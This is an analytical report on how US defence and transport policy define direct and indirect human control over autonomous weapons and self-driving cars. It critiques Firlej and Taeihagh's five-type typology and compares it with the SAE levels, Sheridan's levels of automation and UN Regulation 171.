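# Direct and Indirect Human Control over Autonomous Weapons and Self-Driving Vehicles

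## Why policy asks for human control over weapons and vehicles

Human control over autonomous systems is a principle of public policy. It holds that people should keep a significant degree of judgment over machines that carry out a task, such as driving or attacking a target, without a person performing each step. Governments and campaigners developed the principle for weapons, and some American states have since written versions of it into their laws on self-driving cars. "Human control" has come to mean very different things in the two fields. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) compared the two fields in the United States, using public documents from 2012 to 2018, to see what officials meant by the term once they had to turn it into rules. It found two broad kinds of control. Direct control lets a person act on the machine while it runs, and indirect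 control lets people shape the machine beforehand through design, testing and built-in rules.

### The machines in question

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage (that is, attack) targets "without further intervention by an operator." The Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles closing in on a warship, is a familiar example. In its automatic mode, the crew can switch it off but does not approve each shot. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) counted at least 30 countries with supervised defensive systems of this sort and noted that they had been around for decades without much controversy.

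A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. The usual example is the "fire and forget" missile, which guides itself to an enemy aircraft after a pilot selects the aircraft and launches. The Department of Defense counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a model of tank. A munition sent after that formation is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to find tanks of a certain model somewhere in a district is autonomous, though the hardware might be identical. Some homing missiles lock on only after launch. They still count as semi-autonomous because crews follow procedures meant to ensure that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker activates, so the category depends partly on what the crew does. The directive does not cover mines, which need no operator's decision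 to explode.

SAE International, an engineering body that writes the road vehicle industry's standard vocabulary, grades vehicles by how much of the driving task the machine performs. This task consists of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and responding to what happens on it. It doesn't include choosing the destination or route.

| SAE level | Who does what | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|
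| 0 | The person drives; the car may give a warning or brake for a moment | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | The car handles either steering or speed; the person does the rest | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | The car handles both; the person watches the road and corrects the car | Tesla's Autopilot |
| 3 | The car drives within set conditions; the person takes over when it signals | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot |
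| 4 | The car drives within set conditions and reaches a safe stop without help | Waymo's driverless taxis |
| 5 | The car drives wherever and whenever a competent person could | None in service |

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task at Levels 3 to 5. The "set conditions" in the table are its operational design domain, which is the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances engineers designed it for. If a driverless taxi is built for the mapped streets of a warm city, a snowstorm may be outside its domain.

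The step from Level 2 to Level 3 matters most for human control because at Level 2 and below a person is still supposed to watch the road, however well the car steers itself. The distinction is easy to miss. Firlej and Taeihagh write that most vehicles with automated driving systems are at Level 2, although they place those systems at Levels 3 to 5. This mistake is harmless in an article, but in a statute it could put the duty to watch the road on the wrong party.

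### Why "autonomy" is hard to regulate

One common measure of a machine's autonomy is how little it depends on a person as it goes through the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a model of decision-making that the American fighter pilot John Boyd developed for combat. For example, as a self-driving car approaches a crossing, its cameras and radar register a shape (observe). Its software classifies the shape as a child and predicts where the child will be in two seconds (orient), chooses to brake rather than swerve (decide) and applies the brakes (act).

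This scale may be hard for a regulator to use because several factors affect where a machine falls on it, and a machine can be high on one and low on another. Firlej and Taeihagh's list includes how often an operator has to step in and how well the machine copes with uncertain surroundings. A thermostat runs for years without anyone touching it but can cope with almost nothing new. Dependence can also differ at each stage of the loop, since a machine may observe on its own while a person decides.

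Autonomy is harder to compare when one machine has several functions. Firlej and Taeihagh describe a weapon system as having at least four: mobility, navigation, targeting and triggering. Many precision-guided munitions move and trigger by themselves, and some also navigate by themselves, but a person has chosen the target. Samsung's sentry gun, developed for the border between the two Koreas, finds targets by itself with motion detectors, but it stays where soldiers put it and a person fires it. There is no good way to say which of the two is more autonomous, so a rule that set a ceiling on "autonomy" would have to rank them arbitrarily.

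The Pentagon avoids the question by classifying weapons according to a single function, the selection of targets. Both machines would probably count as semi-autonomous, since the Department of Defense allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find and track potential targets and cue them to an operator, as long as the operator decides which to select. Control of a car can also be divided by function. Adaptive cruise control governs speed but leaves steering to the driver, and even a driverless taxi, which performs the whole driving task, goes where the passenger has asked to go.

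Sources disagree about what counts as "autonomous". Some writers call simple mechanical responses "automatic", rule-based systems "automated", and only machines with some capacity to learn "autonomous". They would call a rule-based defensive gun automated, yet it meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds that the Pentagon's current push to put AI into weapons has exposed the same lack of agreement.

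Firlej and Taeihagh propose asking where the human role is changing, and whether a rule should therefore apply to the machine's design or its operation, rather than trying to define autonomy. This is a better question because an inspector can check the answer, for example whether anyone can stop a weapon after launch. Definitions still matter, though, because whether an American weapon needs special approval from senior officials depends largely on whether it is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous.

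### Where the principle came from

People worried about losing control of weapons before any official policy addressed it. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), quotes a group of experts who met in Berlin in 2010 and warned of "the loss of human control" over lethal force and the conduct of war. The American government was arguably the first to take up the idea in a formal policy, the 2012 directive. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials preferred "judgment" because "control" might suggest constant human input. They did not specify what level is appropriate, and relied instead on procedures such as testing and training, some of which senior officials can waive in an emergency.

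The 2023 revision kept the phrase but changed "human operator" to "operator" in the definitions, as *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* points out. The edit seems to have changed little in substance, because the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person, though readers could take it as a quiet move away from human control.

The rival phrase, "meaningful human control", came from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons. In March 2012 it called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) made that ban part of a wider demand that international law require meaningful human control over individual attacks. Many states welcomed the phrase as a basis for discussion at the first United Nations meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, in May 2014.

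Its reasoning rests on two premises, which Roff, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper written with Richard Moyes of Article 36, set out for delegates in Geneva:

- People broadly regard a machine that applies force with no human control at all as unacceptable.
- A person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding what is going on, does not exercise control in any real sense.

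Horowitz and Scharre illustrate the second premise with a person who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon. The person fires the weapon every time but has no control over its use.

The premises rule out two extremes but don't settle what lies between them. Roff and Moyes wrote that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that people still have to define the concept together. Their own account has four elements. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent; the user should have accurate information about the aim, the machine and the setting; a person should act in time and some means of timely intervention should exist; and somebody should be accountable afterwards. Much of this work falls to engineers, testers and trainers long before any attack. UNIDIR had already noticed that some people took "human control" to mean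 an operator who watches the system and makes every critical decision, while others thought that good design and reliable, predictable functioning could be enough.

It was also unclear what people were supposed to control. UNIDIR found that the phrase was often used without saying whether it referred to the weapon system, to certain critical functions or to each attack. Like Article 36, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic called for control over individual attacks, not only over operations as a whole, in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*. The difference matters because a commander who carefully plans and orders the launch of fifty autonomous munitions controls the operation, but may know nothing about any individual strike.

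Strict versions of the principle would rule out weapons that soldiers have long used. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group of academics, asked that a commander have full awareness of the target area and a means of rapidly calling off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers have lacked both since the catapult, and that nobody can recall a thrown stone. They proposed a less demanding standard that requires an informed and conscious decision, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and a tested weapon in the hands of trained people. Their objection is sound as a test of definitions, since a standard that every archer fails does not identify anything particular to autonomy. It is weaker as a guide to what should be allowed, because a person chooses where to throw a stone, and long acceptance of stones is little evidence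 about weapons that select targets after launch. Roff and Moyes left open how far present practice should set the norm for the future.

### Opposite starting points

While diplomats debated how to keep humans in control of weapons, American transport officials were planning for vehicles without human drivers. In 2018 the Department of Transportation issued *Preparing for the Future of Transportation: Automated Vehicles 3.0*, known as AV 3.0. It is voluntary guidance, but Firlej and Taeihagh treat it as the country's de facto policy on self-driving vehicles. Several federal safety standards were written on the assumption that someone in the vehicle could control it, and many included test procedures designed for a human driver. The department therefore adapted the terms "driver" and "operator" so that they could include an automated system. Federal rules would "no longer assume" that a driver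 is human, or that any human is on board. The guidance still included safety drivers in road tests as a secondary precaution, but the department expected them to matter less over time. Many states disagreed and held that a human must retain control, and some of them passed laws that required safety drivers.

Autonomous weapons raise fear and self-driving vehicles raise hope, roughly because each debate compares the machine with a different alternative. Crashes on American roads kill well over 30,000 people a year, nearly all of them with a human driving, so a machine that drives better would save lives, and the driver looks like part of the problem. A soldier can hold fire, an option that has no equivalent in traffic, and delegating that decision to a machine may add deaths as well as prevent them.

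Both departments' positions are more mixed than their language suggests. The Pentagon wants more automation, and its directive permits autonomous weapons, though most need senior approval. On the transport side, a Level 3 car still needs a person who can take over. Defence policy is also changing, under pressure for speed as well as caution. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026, that ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, to keep pace with AI. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary that a hurried revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment over force. The 90 days ran out in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by early October. On September 30, it announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to build and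 supply autonomous systems across the armed forces, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

### What control is for

People who ask for human control want different things from it, and not all of them make sense for a car.

Safety is the most obvious reason to ask for human control. Horowitz and Scharre, who call it controllability, worry about a weapon that works lawfully in normal conditions but attacks many wrong targets after a malfunction or a surprise on the battlefield. Vehicles raise almost the same concern, since one software fault can affect every car in a fleet. But safety supports human control only where the human makes things safer. Firlej and Taeihagh note that Level 2 systems give many drivers an illusion of confidence, which is a reason to doubt that the driver is a reliable backup. If cars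 crash less without a driver, safety becomes a reason to remove the driver.

The argument from lawfulness applies less well to vehicles than to weapons. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and these duties fall on people. Horowitz and Scharre describe two camps. One sees human control as a way to ensure that weapons comply with this law. The other sees it as an additional requirement, so a weapon without it could be illegal even if it complied with everything else. Traffic law also requires some judgment, but much of it consists of fixed rules about lights, lanes and speeds, which engineers can write into software more easily than proportionality. Legislators can also change whom traffic law addresses, as AV 3.0 proposed to do with the word "driver", whereas a defence ministry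 cannot redefine "attacker" in the Geneva Conventions by issuing guidance.

In the weapons debate, the most important reason for human control is responsibility. People fear an "accountability gap", where a weapon hits the wrong target and nobody is answerable because nobody chose that target. Horowitz and Scharre cite a case from 2003, when the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft early in the Iraq War and killed the pilots. Cars raise the same problem, because it is unclear who the driver is once the system does the driving. But the law has more tools for cars, because a legislature can make the manufacturer or fleet owner pay, which settles most of the matter for many crash victims. Compensation does not settle moral responsibility, which Horowitz and Scharre distinguish from legal accountability. On this view, some decisions about killing are moral judgments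 that a human ought to make, even if a machine could make them lawfully.

The argument from dignity goes a step further in the same direction. Horowitz and Scharre mention it only in a footnote citing the philosopher Peter Asaro, who derives the requirement of human control from rights to human dignity. The usual argument is that no one should be killed by a machine's calculation without a human having considered that death. No test result could answer this objection, because it does not depend on the machine's accuracy. The argument has little force for ordinary driving, since nobody sends a car out to kill. It is more relevant to unavoidable crashes, where programmers may have decided in advance whom the car will endanger. A rule that sorted pedestrians by age might offend their dignity, but one that minimised the force of a collision hardly would.

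## The typology of direct and indirect control

### What Firlej and Taeihagh studied

Firlej and Taeihagh chose defence and transport because the two departments' official statements take opposite positions, which makes it easier to see whether the detailed rules differ as much as the statements do. For each field, they began with the main policy document (Directive 3000.09 for weapons, AV 3.0 for vehicles) and then read the more detailed rules. For weapons, these were the directive's annexes, an Army targeting manual, the Pentagon's procedures for approving new equipment, reports by its advisory Defense Science Board, and the rules on legal review of weapons. For vehicles, they were mostly state laws, because states write most of the rules on automated driving.

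Firlej and Taeihagh call the step from general policy to specific rules "operationalisation" and distinguish it from implementation, which is the delivery of the policy in practice. For example, a state that wants people to keep control of self-driving cars might operationalise this aim by requiring a licensed driver in the front seat. Police checks for a driver would be part of implementation, and any reduction in deaths would be an outcome. The study covers only operationalisation, so its typology records the kinds of control that officials wrote down and is not evidence that any of them works.

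Researchers who study implementation often criticise top-down methods for assuming that central policymakers have clear objectives and control over how their policies are carried out. Firlej and Taeihagh reply that this matters less for a study of how officials understand a term than for a study of practice. Their reliance on public sources is a more serious limitation. The military keeps its rules of engagement secret, and they concede that those rules may describe the operator's tasks in more detail. Unclassified documents can also be unavailable. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revised targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April but has not released, although it is unclassified. The public can only get the 2018 version, so anyone who repeated the study today with the same method would miss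 the revision.

### Two questions and five kinds of control

Firlej and Taeihagh found two kinds of control in the rules for weapons, which they named "finger on the button" and "control-by-design". They found a similar pair in the rules for vehicles, "hands on the wheel" and "control-by-design". They then merged these pairs into direct and indirect control, which they divided into five types according to who operates the machine and who can intervene.

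| Type | Who operates | Who can intervene | Key requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Direct:** human in the loop | Human | Human | A qualified operator who takes an active part; a machine that completes its task in the time the operator intends |
| **Direct:** human on the loop | System | Human | An operator who is present and has the right credentials; a manual override that works at any time |
| **Direct:** remote control | System or human | Human | A link to a qualified operator; two-way communication; monitoring information |
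| **Indirect:** design control as default | System | System or human | Testing of hardware and software; compliance with the law; malfunction alerts; communication and location technology; a data recorder; operator credentials |
| **Indirect:** control by ethical code | System | System | Everything required for design control, plus ethical guidelines for developers |

Smith (2016), a law professor who works on automated driving, points out in *Controlling Humans and Machines* that "control" can mean either commandeering something or merely checking it. This is roughly the difference between a human in the loop, who runs the machine, and a human on the loop, who can stop or correct a machine that runs itself. Smith adds that SAE deliberately avoided the general term "control" when it wrote its levels, and instead listed what the driver and the system each do. Firlej and Taeihagh keep the word,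 but one can also answer their two questions without first deciding how much authority "control" implies.

The article defines "in the loop" in two ways. In its discussion of weapons, the term covers machines that can select targets and use force only on a human command. In its final typology, the term means "constant and uninterrupted physical control", as in driving. An officer who approves a strike proposed by a computer is in the loop under the first definition but not the second. This report uses the first, which is more useful because the second would exclude most modern weapons that need a person's approval.

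In the two indirect types of control, the people involved may be nowhere near the machine when it acts. Under design control as default, engineers and testers shape the machine's behaviour beforehand, and a built-in safeguard may stop it if something goes wrong. Control by ethical code covers moral choices. If a crash is half a second away, no passenger can take over, and the car does what its developers decided it should do in such cases. Firlej and Taeihagh regard this type as particularly human because somebody has made a deliberate moral choice. They also found that the rules at the time barely dealt with it.

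### Four machines, step by step

An ordinary car is the simplest case. The driver operates it by steering, braking and accelerating, and is also the one who can correct a mistake. Because a human does both, this is control in the loop. It requires the driver to have a licence and the car to respond promptly when the driver turns the wheel.

During a robotaxi trial, the software drives while an employee sits behind the wheel. Because the employee can intervene, the human is on the loop, and the rules need to cover the employee's qualifications and a manual override. If the company removes the employee from the car but lets control room staff take over the driving, the taxi falls under remote control. If nobody can take over, only the indirect types of control remain.

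For a remotely piloted drone, both answers are again "human" as long as the pilot flies it by hand from a ground station, so the drone belongs under both control in the loop and remote control. If the pilot switches on the autopilot for a long flight and only watches, the pilot moves from in the loop to on the loop for flying, but can still be in the loop for firing. Human Rights Watch (2013) gives the armed drones of the time as its example of a "human-in-the-loop weapon" because they needed a human command to select a target and fire.

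When the crew of a warship sets an air-defence gun to automatic, the gun detects an incoming missile, selects it and fires. The system operates the gun, but the crew can switch it off, so the human is on the loop. In its 2012 directive, the Department of Defense called this a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system" and defined it by the operators' ability to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If the crew instead uses a mode in which it must order each shot, the human is in the loop, even though the gun's hardware has not changed.

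These cases suggest that the typology classifies arrangements rather than machines. A clear classification requires a specific function, such as flying or firing, and a specific moment. The moment matters for a "fire and forget" missile because a pilot can decide whether it will attack and what it will hit only until launch. After that, no one can call it back, and the only human control left is the pilot's earlier choice and the work of the people who designed and tested the missile.

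### Layers that can coexist

Most machines are under several kinds of control at once, so it is a mistake to assign each one to a single row of the five-row table. Firlej and Taeihagh write that direct control "works necessarily in conjunction with default control features". An override button, for example, is itself part of the design. Engineers have to include it, testers have to confirm that it still works when other parts fail, and trainers have to teach people when to press it. It is direct control because somebody decides during the operation whether to use it.

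Indirect control can take over when direct control fails. If a drone's radio link drops, the pilot loses direct control, and the drone does whatever its designers provided for. In 2012, the Department of Defense required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms be unable, after losing communications, to select and attack targets that an authorised person had not already selected. Human choice still governed the attack even though no human could reach the weapon. The department left the sentence containing this rule out of its 2023 revision, but it still counts degraded communications as a possible cause of failure.

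For the air-defence gun, the layers are the crew's off switch, the testing of the radar and software, and limits on what the gun may shoot at. Under US Defense Department policy, a supervised weapon can skip the special review by senior officials if it defends a crewed ship or a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks. The 2012 version of the policy did not exempt weapons that select humans as targets, and the 2023 version refers only to equipment ("materiel") as a target. The department therefore waives the senior review where it thinks supervision and a narrow task make up for its absence.

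The typology has no rule for weighing the loss of one form of control against the gain of another. It can show that a driverless taxi has lost the employee behind the wheel and gained a data recorder and a malfunction alert, but not whether the taxi is now under more or less human control. Determining that would require a common measure for very different things, and Firlej and Taeihagh do not attempt one.

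### Weak points in the typology

The article first defines indirect control as "a level of trust one can have in the performance" of the system, but by the end it treats indirect control as a set of design requirements. A system can have one without the other. A driver who has watched a car steer itself perfectly for a month may trust it completely, although no one has tested it in snow. If trust were control, this driver would have gained control by becoming complacent. A good test may also reveal a fault, which reduces trust but gives engineers the knowledge they need to fix it.

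In their conclusion, Firlej and Taeihagh hint at a reasonable solution: the design requirements are the control, and they are meant to produce trust. This reading works for testing and certification, and it is the one that applies here. It fits less well with another of their formulations, borrowed from the Pentagon, in which indirect control consists of the capabilities that let an operator exercise appropriate judgment. They note that the transport rules contain no such requirement. A driverless taxi can be extremely reliable even if no one can exercise judgment over it, so reliability and room for human judgment should have been separate entries in the typology.

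Remote control is a weak category because "remote" describes where a person is, whereas "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe what the person has the authority to do. Firlej and Taeihagh accept that remote control can take either form, which is why their table gives "system or human" as the operator. The best defence of a separate row is that distance creates practical needs that don't arise when the operator sits in the machine. Somebody has to specify the communication link, the information that reaches the operator and what happens when the link fails. But it would be clearer to specify the person's authority first and then add that it is exercised from a distance. Otherwise a person who flies an aircraft from a desk and one who monitors twenty cars end up in the same row.

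A more serious problem concerns the evidence for direct control of weapons. Firlej and Taeihagh base their claim of direct control, the "finger on the button", on one clause of the 2012 directive. It provides that weapons should complete engagements in a timeframe consistent with the intentions of commanders and operators and, if they cannot, should "terminate engagements or seek additional human operator input before continuing". They conclude that a human operator can override the weapon when it fails to finish in time. But the clause requires the weapon, not the operator, to act. For example, a munition ordered to search for a radar for thirty minutes might find nothing and then either shut itself down or request instructions. If it shuts down, no human has done anything since launch. If it requests instructions, a human decides, but only because the weapon was programmed to ask.

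The clause is therefore mainly a rule about design, and the department lists it among the results that testing and training must secure. Scharre (2023) notes that the 2023 revision added a limit on geographic area to the existing limit on time, and that the measures must now "provide sufficient confidence" in the result, where they once had to "ensure" it. The new wording confirms that the rule is mainly about design, since this kind of confidence comes from testing rather than live monitoring.

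Firlej and Taeihagh could have found better support elsewhere in the same document. The glossary's definition of a human-supervised weapon includes the power to intervene. Another paragraph requires that interfaces give trained operators clear procedures to activate and deactivate system functions. The 2023 text adds that the department will design AI capabilities so that people can disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. American policy therefore does provide for human override, and the type "human on the loop" remains valid. Their claim that both direct and indirect control are required while such weapons operate is weaker, because the glossary describes one class of autonomous weapon without requiring every weapon to belong to it, and a procedure for deactivating functions may be useless once a munition has left the aircraft.

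The comparison between the sectors is also uneven because Directive 3000.09 is an order from the Pentagon to its own staff, while AV 3.0 is advice to companies and states. Some of the contrast could come from the type of document rather than from different views on human control, since an author who cannot compel anyone has little reason to write strict requirements. Firlej and Taeihagh answer part of this objection well by pointing out that federal officials deliberately chose voluntary guidance, which is some evidence of how much they valued a human driver. The difference in legal force is also smaller than the documents' titles suggest, because the state laws in the study are binding and the Pentagon's senior officials can seek waivers of some of the directive's requirements in an emergency.

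But the state laws create a problem for the top-down method, which presumes that central policymakers set an aim and lower officials fill in the details. This is a fair description of the Pentagon but not of road transport. The District of Columbia legislated in 2012 and Connecticut in 2017, before AV 3.0 existed, and both required a human driver, which the later federal guidance did not insist on. They were making their own policy rather than implementing a federal one. The laws still show what legislators understood by control, which is all the typology needs, but they are weaker support for any conclusion about how "the United States" translated a single principle.

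All the evidence comes from one country, as Firlej and Taeihagh make clear, but an example from Smith suggests that the distinction between direct and indirect control also applies elsewhere. Two international treaties on road traffic require that drivers be able to control their vehicles "at all times", and European governments worried that this would hinder automated cars. In 2014 the United Nations committee responsible for the treaties backed an amendment to one of them. Under the new wording, a system is acceptable if the driver can override it or switch it off, which is direct control. A system without an override is also acceptable if it complies with international vehicle regulations, which is indirect control. Diplomats thus drew much the same distinction several years before the study. The five finer types have less support from abroad, and the requirements attached to them are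 plainly American.

### A missing case, and a question of description

The table leaves out another possible pair of answers to the two questions, in which a human operates the machine and the system intervenes. Smith's examples include speed limiters, ignition locks that stop a drunk person from starting a car, and geofencing that might prevent an attack on a hospital. Automatic emergency braking is similar. Smith fears that a general commitment to human control could make such restraints harder to defend, because they take discretion away from the person at the controls. He cites an account of the early Cold War in which the United States Air Force generally resisted technical safeguards on nuclear weapons because it worried they might make the weapons harder to use in a conflict.

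Firlej and Taeihagh could rightly call an ignition lock indirect control like any other, since people designed it and legislators may have required it. But the word "human" in their table then covers both the person who designed the lock and the person it keeps from driving. A weapon's designer, commander and operator may also want different things, so "a human can intervene" is not very informative unless it specifies which human.

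Smith also raises a difficulty about the word "operates", although he does not have this typology in mind. The Harpy, for example, is an Israeli weapon that flies over a wide area looking for enemy radars and dives into those it finds. One could say that a commander has attacked every radar in the area and the weapon merely restricts the attack by sparing everything else, which makes the human look like the operator. One could equally say that the commander switched on a machine that chooses its own targets, which makes the system look like the operator, even though the hardware and the result are the same.

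Specifying the function before asking who performs it avoids this problem. Otherwise, the person filling in the table can answer the two questions however they prefer. If the function is selecting an individual target, the Harpy performs it, even if the attack is called "restricted". The Pentagon already takes this approach by basing its definitions on who selects the targets.

### Comparison with Sheridan's ten levels

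The main alternative to a typology is a ranking, which orders machines from least to most automated. Firlej and Taeihagh mention the best-known ranking as evidence that automation is a matter of degree. Thomas Sheridan, an American engineer, and William Verplank devised it in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. The table below follows the wording Sheridan published with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000, and its last column gives the closest match in the typology.

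| Level | What the computer does | Closest type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | In the loop |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop |
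| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | On the loop if the person can still intervene; otherwise design control |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | As at level 7 |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Design control |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Design control |

Sheridan's scale is better at showing how a person's role can shrink while the label stays the same. Five of its ten levels count as "in the loop" in the typology. At level 2 an officer might compare every possible target and choose one, while at level 5 the officer might only press "approve" on the single target the computer proposes. The typology puts both in the same category, although the second officer may be close to the person who presses a button whenever a light comes on. Sheridan's scale also gives a time-limited veto its own level, level 6, although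 it doesn't distinguish two seconds from two minutes. Firlej and Taeihagh find this kind of veto difficult to classify. They imagine a "Weapon B" that picks its own target and leaves the operator very little time to veto the attack, and they ask whether a human really controls it. Their table groups the weapon with every other machine that has an override.

The scale leaves out nearly everything that happens before the machine starts. An airbag and an improvised land mine both belong at level 10 because they go off without anyone's approval. The airbag is the product of years of crash tests and safety standards, while the mine may have had none, but the scale does not record this difference. The typology records it under design control. It can also record an ethical code or a remote operator, neither of which corresponds to a particular level on the scale.

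A single number also cannot adequately describe machines that do several things. The 2000 paper therefore rated four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A drone might then score high on gathering information and low on choosing an action. This is an improvement, but a profile of four ratings no longer shows which of two machines is "more automated" overall. Smith reports that the Defense Science Board rejected levels of automation altogether in 2012, preferring to treat people as parts of a larger system.

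The two schemes are more useful together, because the typology identifies which kinds of control exist and the scale shows how much is left for a person to decide. The Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine illustrates this. According to NDTV, it describes current practice as systems "in which a human initiates actions" and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the typology, this is a move from in the loop to on the loop. The reported wording does not make clear whether an officer would have a chance to veto a strike (level 6 on the scale) or would learn of it afterwards (level 7). The doctrine also suggests that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", which would leave only control by design. Asked about the report, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

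## Human approval of each action

A person is in the loop for a function when the machine cannot carry it out until the person performs or approves the particular action. One test is whether the machine waits if the person does nothing. For example, an operator is in the loop if a drone holds its fire when the operator ignores its request to shoot. Lena Trabucco, a specialist in international law who writes for West Point's Modern War Institute, imagines a drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that they will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds and requests permission to strike. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires, one second before the end of what it has identified as the best conditions, and kills six noncombatants. The operator had a chance to answer the request but was not in the loop, because the drone could fire without approval.

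### Approving an act and operating a machine

The definition covers two quite different activities. An officer decides on each strike separately and can often delay the decision, since no strike happens without approval. A driver makes small corrections to steering and speed continuously, because the car would otherwise leave its lane.

An inattentive driver soon sees from the road that something is wrong, but an inattentive officer may approve bad strikes for weeks without noticing, because the officer sees only the evidence on the screen and may never learn who was in the building. Rules for drivers therefore need to ensure skill and attention, while rules for approval need to ensure that officers have good information, enough time and real freedom to refuse.

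UNECE, the United Nations body that writes vehicle rules for many countries, covers Level 2 systems in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The regulation distinguishes three ways a manoeuvre such as a lane change can begin.

| Manoeuvre | The driver's part | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | Commands the manoeuvre without a request from the system | The car stays in its lane |
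| Driver-confirmed | Approves a manoeuvre that the system proposes | The car stays in its lane |
| System-initiated | Receives notice and can intervene | The car carries out the manoeuvre |

Suppose a car on a motorway comes up behind a slow lorry. For a driver-confirmed lane change, the system shows the proposed manoeuvre on a display and gives the driver "sufficient time" to confirm it, a period the regulation does not define in seconds. If the driver does not respond, or the car is already warning the driver about inattention, the car must stay in its lane. After the driver confirms, the system must still check that the target lane is clear and that there is still a reason to change lanes. The driver can override the steering during the manoeuvre, and doing so must not take more than 50 newtons of force, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag.

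The driver approves the decision to change lanes (in the loop) and supervises the steering that carries it out (on the loop). This works well because if the driver does not respond, the car can nearly always stay behind a lorry for another minute. Few ordinary steering decisions have such a safe default, so no one could drive by approving each correction.

However, a driver can approve an action without thinking about it. The system must monitor the driver's hands and eyes, and above 10 km/h it must warn the driver no more than five seconds after they look away. But UNECE concedes that such monitoring cannot directly detect whether the driver's mind is wandering, so a driver could watch the road and confirm a lane change while thinking about something else.

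Newer versions of the regulation let manufacturers omit the confirmation. The 2024 text mentioned system-initiated manoeuvres but left most of their specific requirements blank. A first series of amendments, which the United Nations (2025) declared binding from 26 September 2025, added the missing requirements. It provides for these manoeuvres and lets some systems skip requests to put hands on the wheel, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), an entry in a database of vehicle rules.

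A UN committee adopted a second series of amendments in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Countries have six months to object, so the amendments cannot take effect before December. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, writes in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that the draft would let cars overtake without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on it everywhere else. The council objects that people are bad at supervising a machine for long periods, a problem that concerns the power to override.

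For these manoeuvres, the driver moves from being in the loop to being on the loop. The justification for the change seems weak so far. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) reproduces the minutes of a January meeting at which China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions. The head of the drafting group replied that each phase added new uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies. Norway's representative worried that the new features might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

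### The American argument for judgment over control

In August 2018, the American delegation to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons explained why it disliked "human control" as a standard. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) contains an argument that one can set out in four premises:

1. Control over a weapon is different from judgment over the use of force. An operator could control every aspect of a weapon but exercise little judgment, if all the operator does is reflexively press a button to approve the strikes it recommends.
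2. Automation can improve an operator's judgment by taking over basic tasks and leaving more time to understand the wider situation.
3. Automation can also carry out human intentions directly, sometimes better than a person at the controls could.
4. What matters most, when force is necessary, is that it carries out the intentions of commanders and operators.

The delegation concluded that states should ensure "appropriate" human judgment, that what is appropriate varies with the weapon and the setting, and that less human involvement is sometimes more appropriate.

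The first premise is true if "control" means only that nothing happens without the operator. But the delegation says its imaginary operator has "meaningful control", and campaigners had already said that anyone who presses a button without understanding lacks it. The example therefore refutes a rule that requires only a button press, but not the campaigners' standard. It also doesn't show that approval is useless, since a commander could respond to reflexive approvals by giving operators more time and better information.

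Firlej and Taeihagh quote this passage as evidence that American policy separates judgment at the design stage from direct control. Their quotation ends with "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation" and omits the delegation's next sentence. That sentence is the second premise, which concerns an operator who judges better during the operation because software has taken over the routine work. They are right that the delegation also valued design, but this part of its argument is about direct control.

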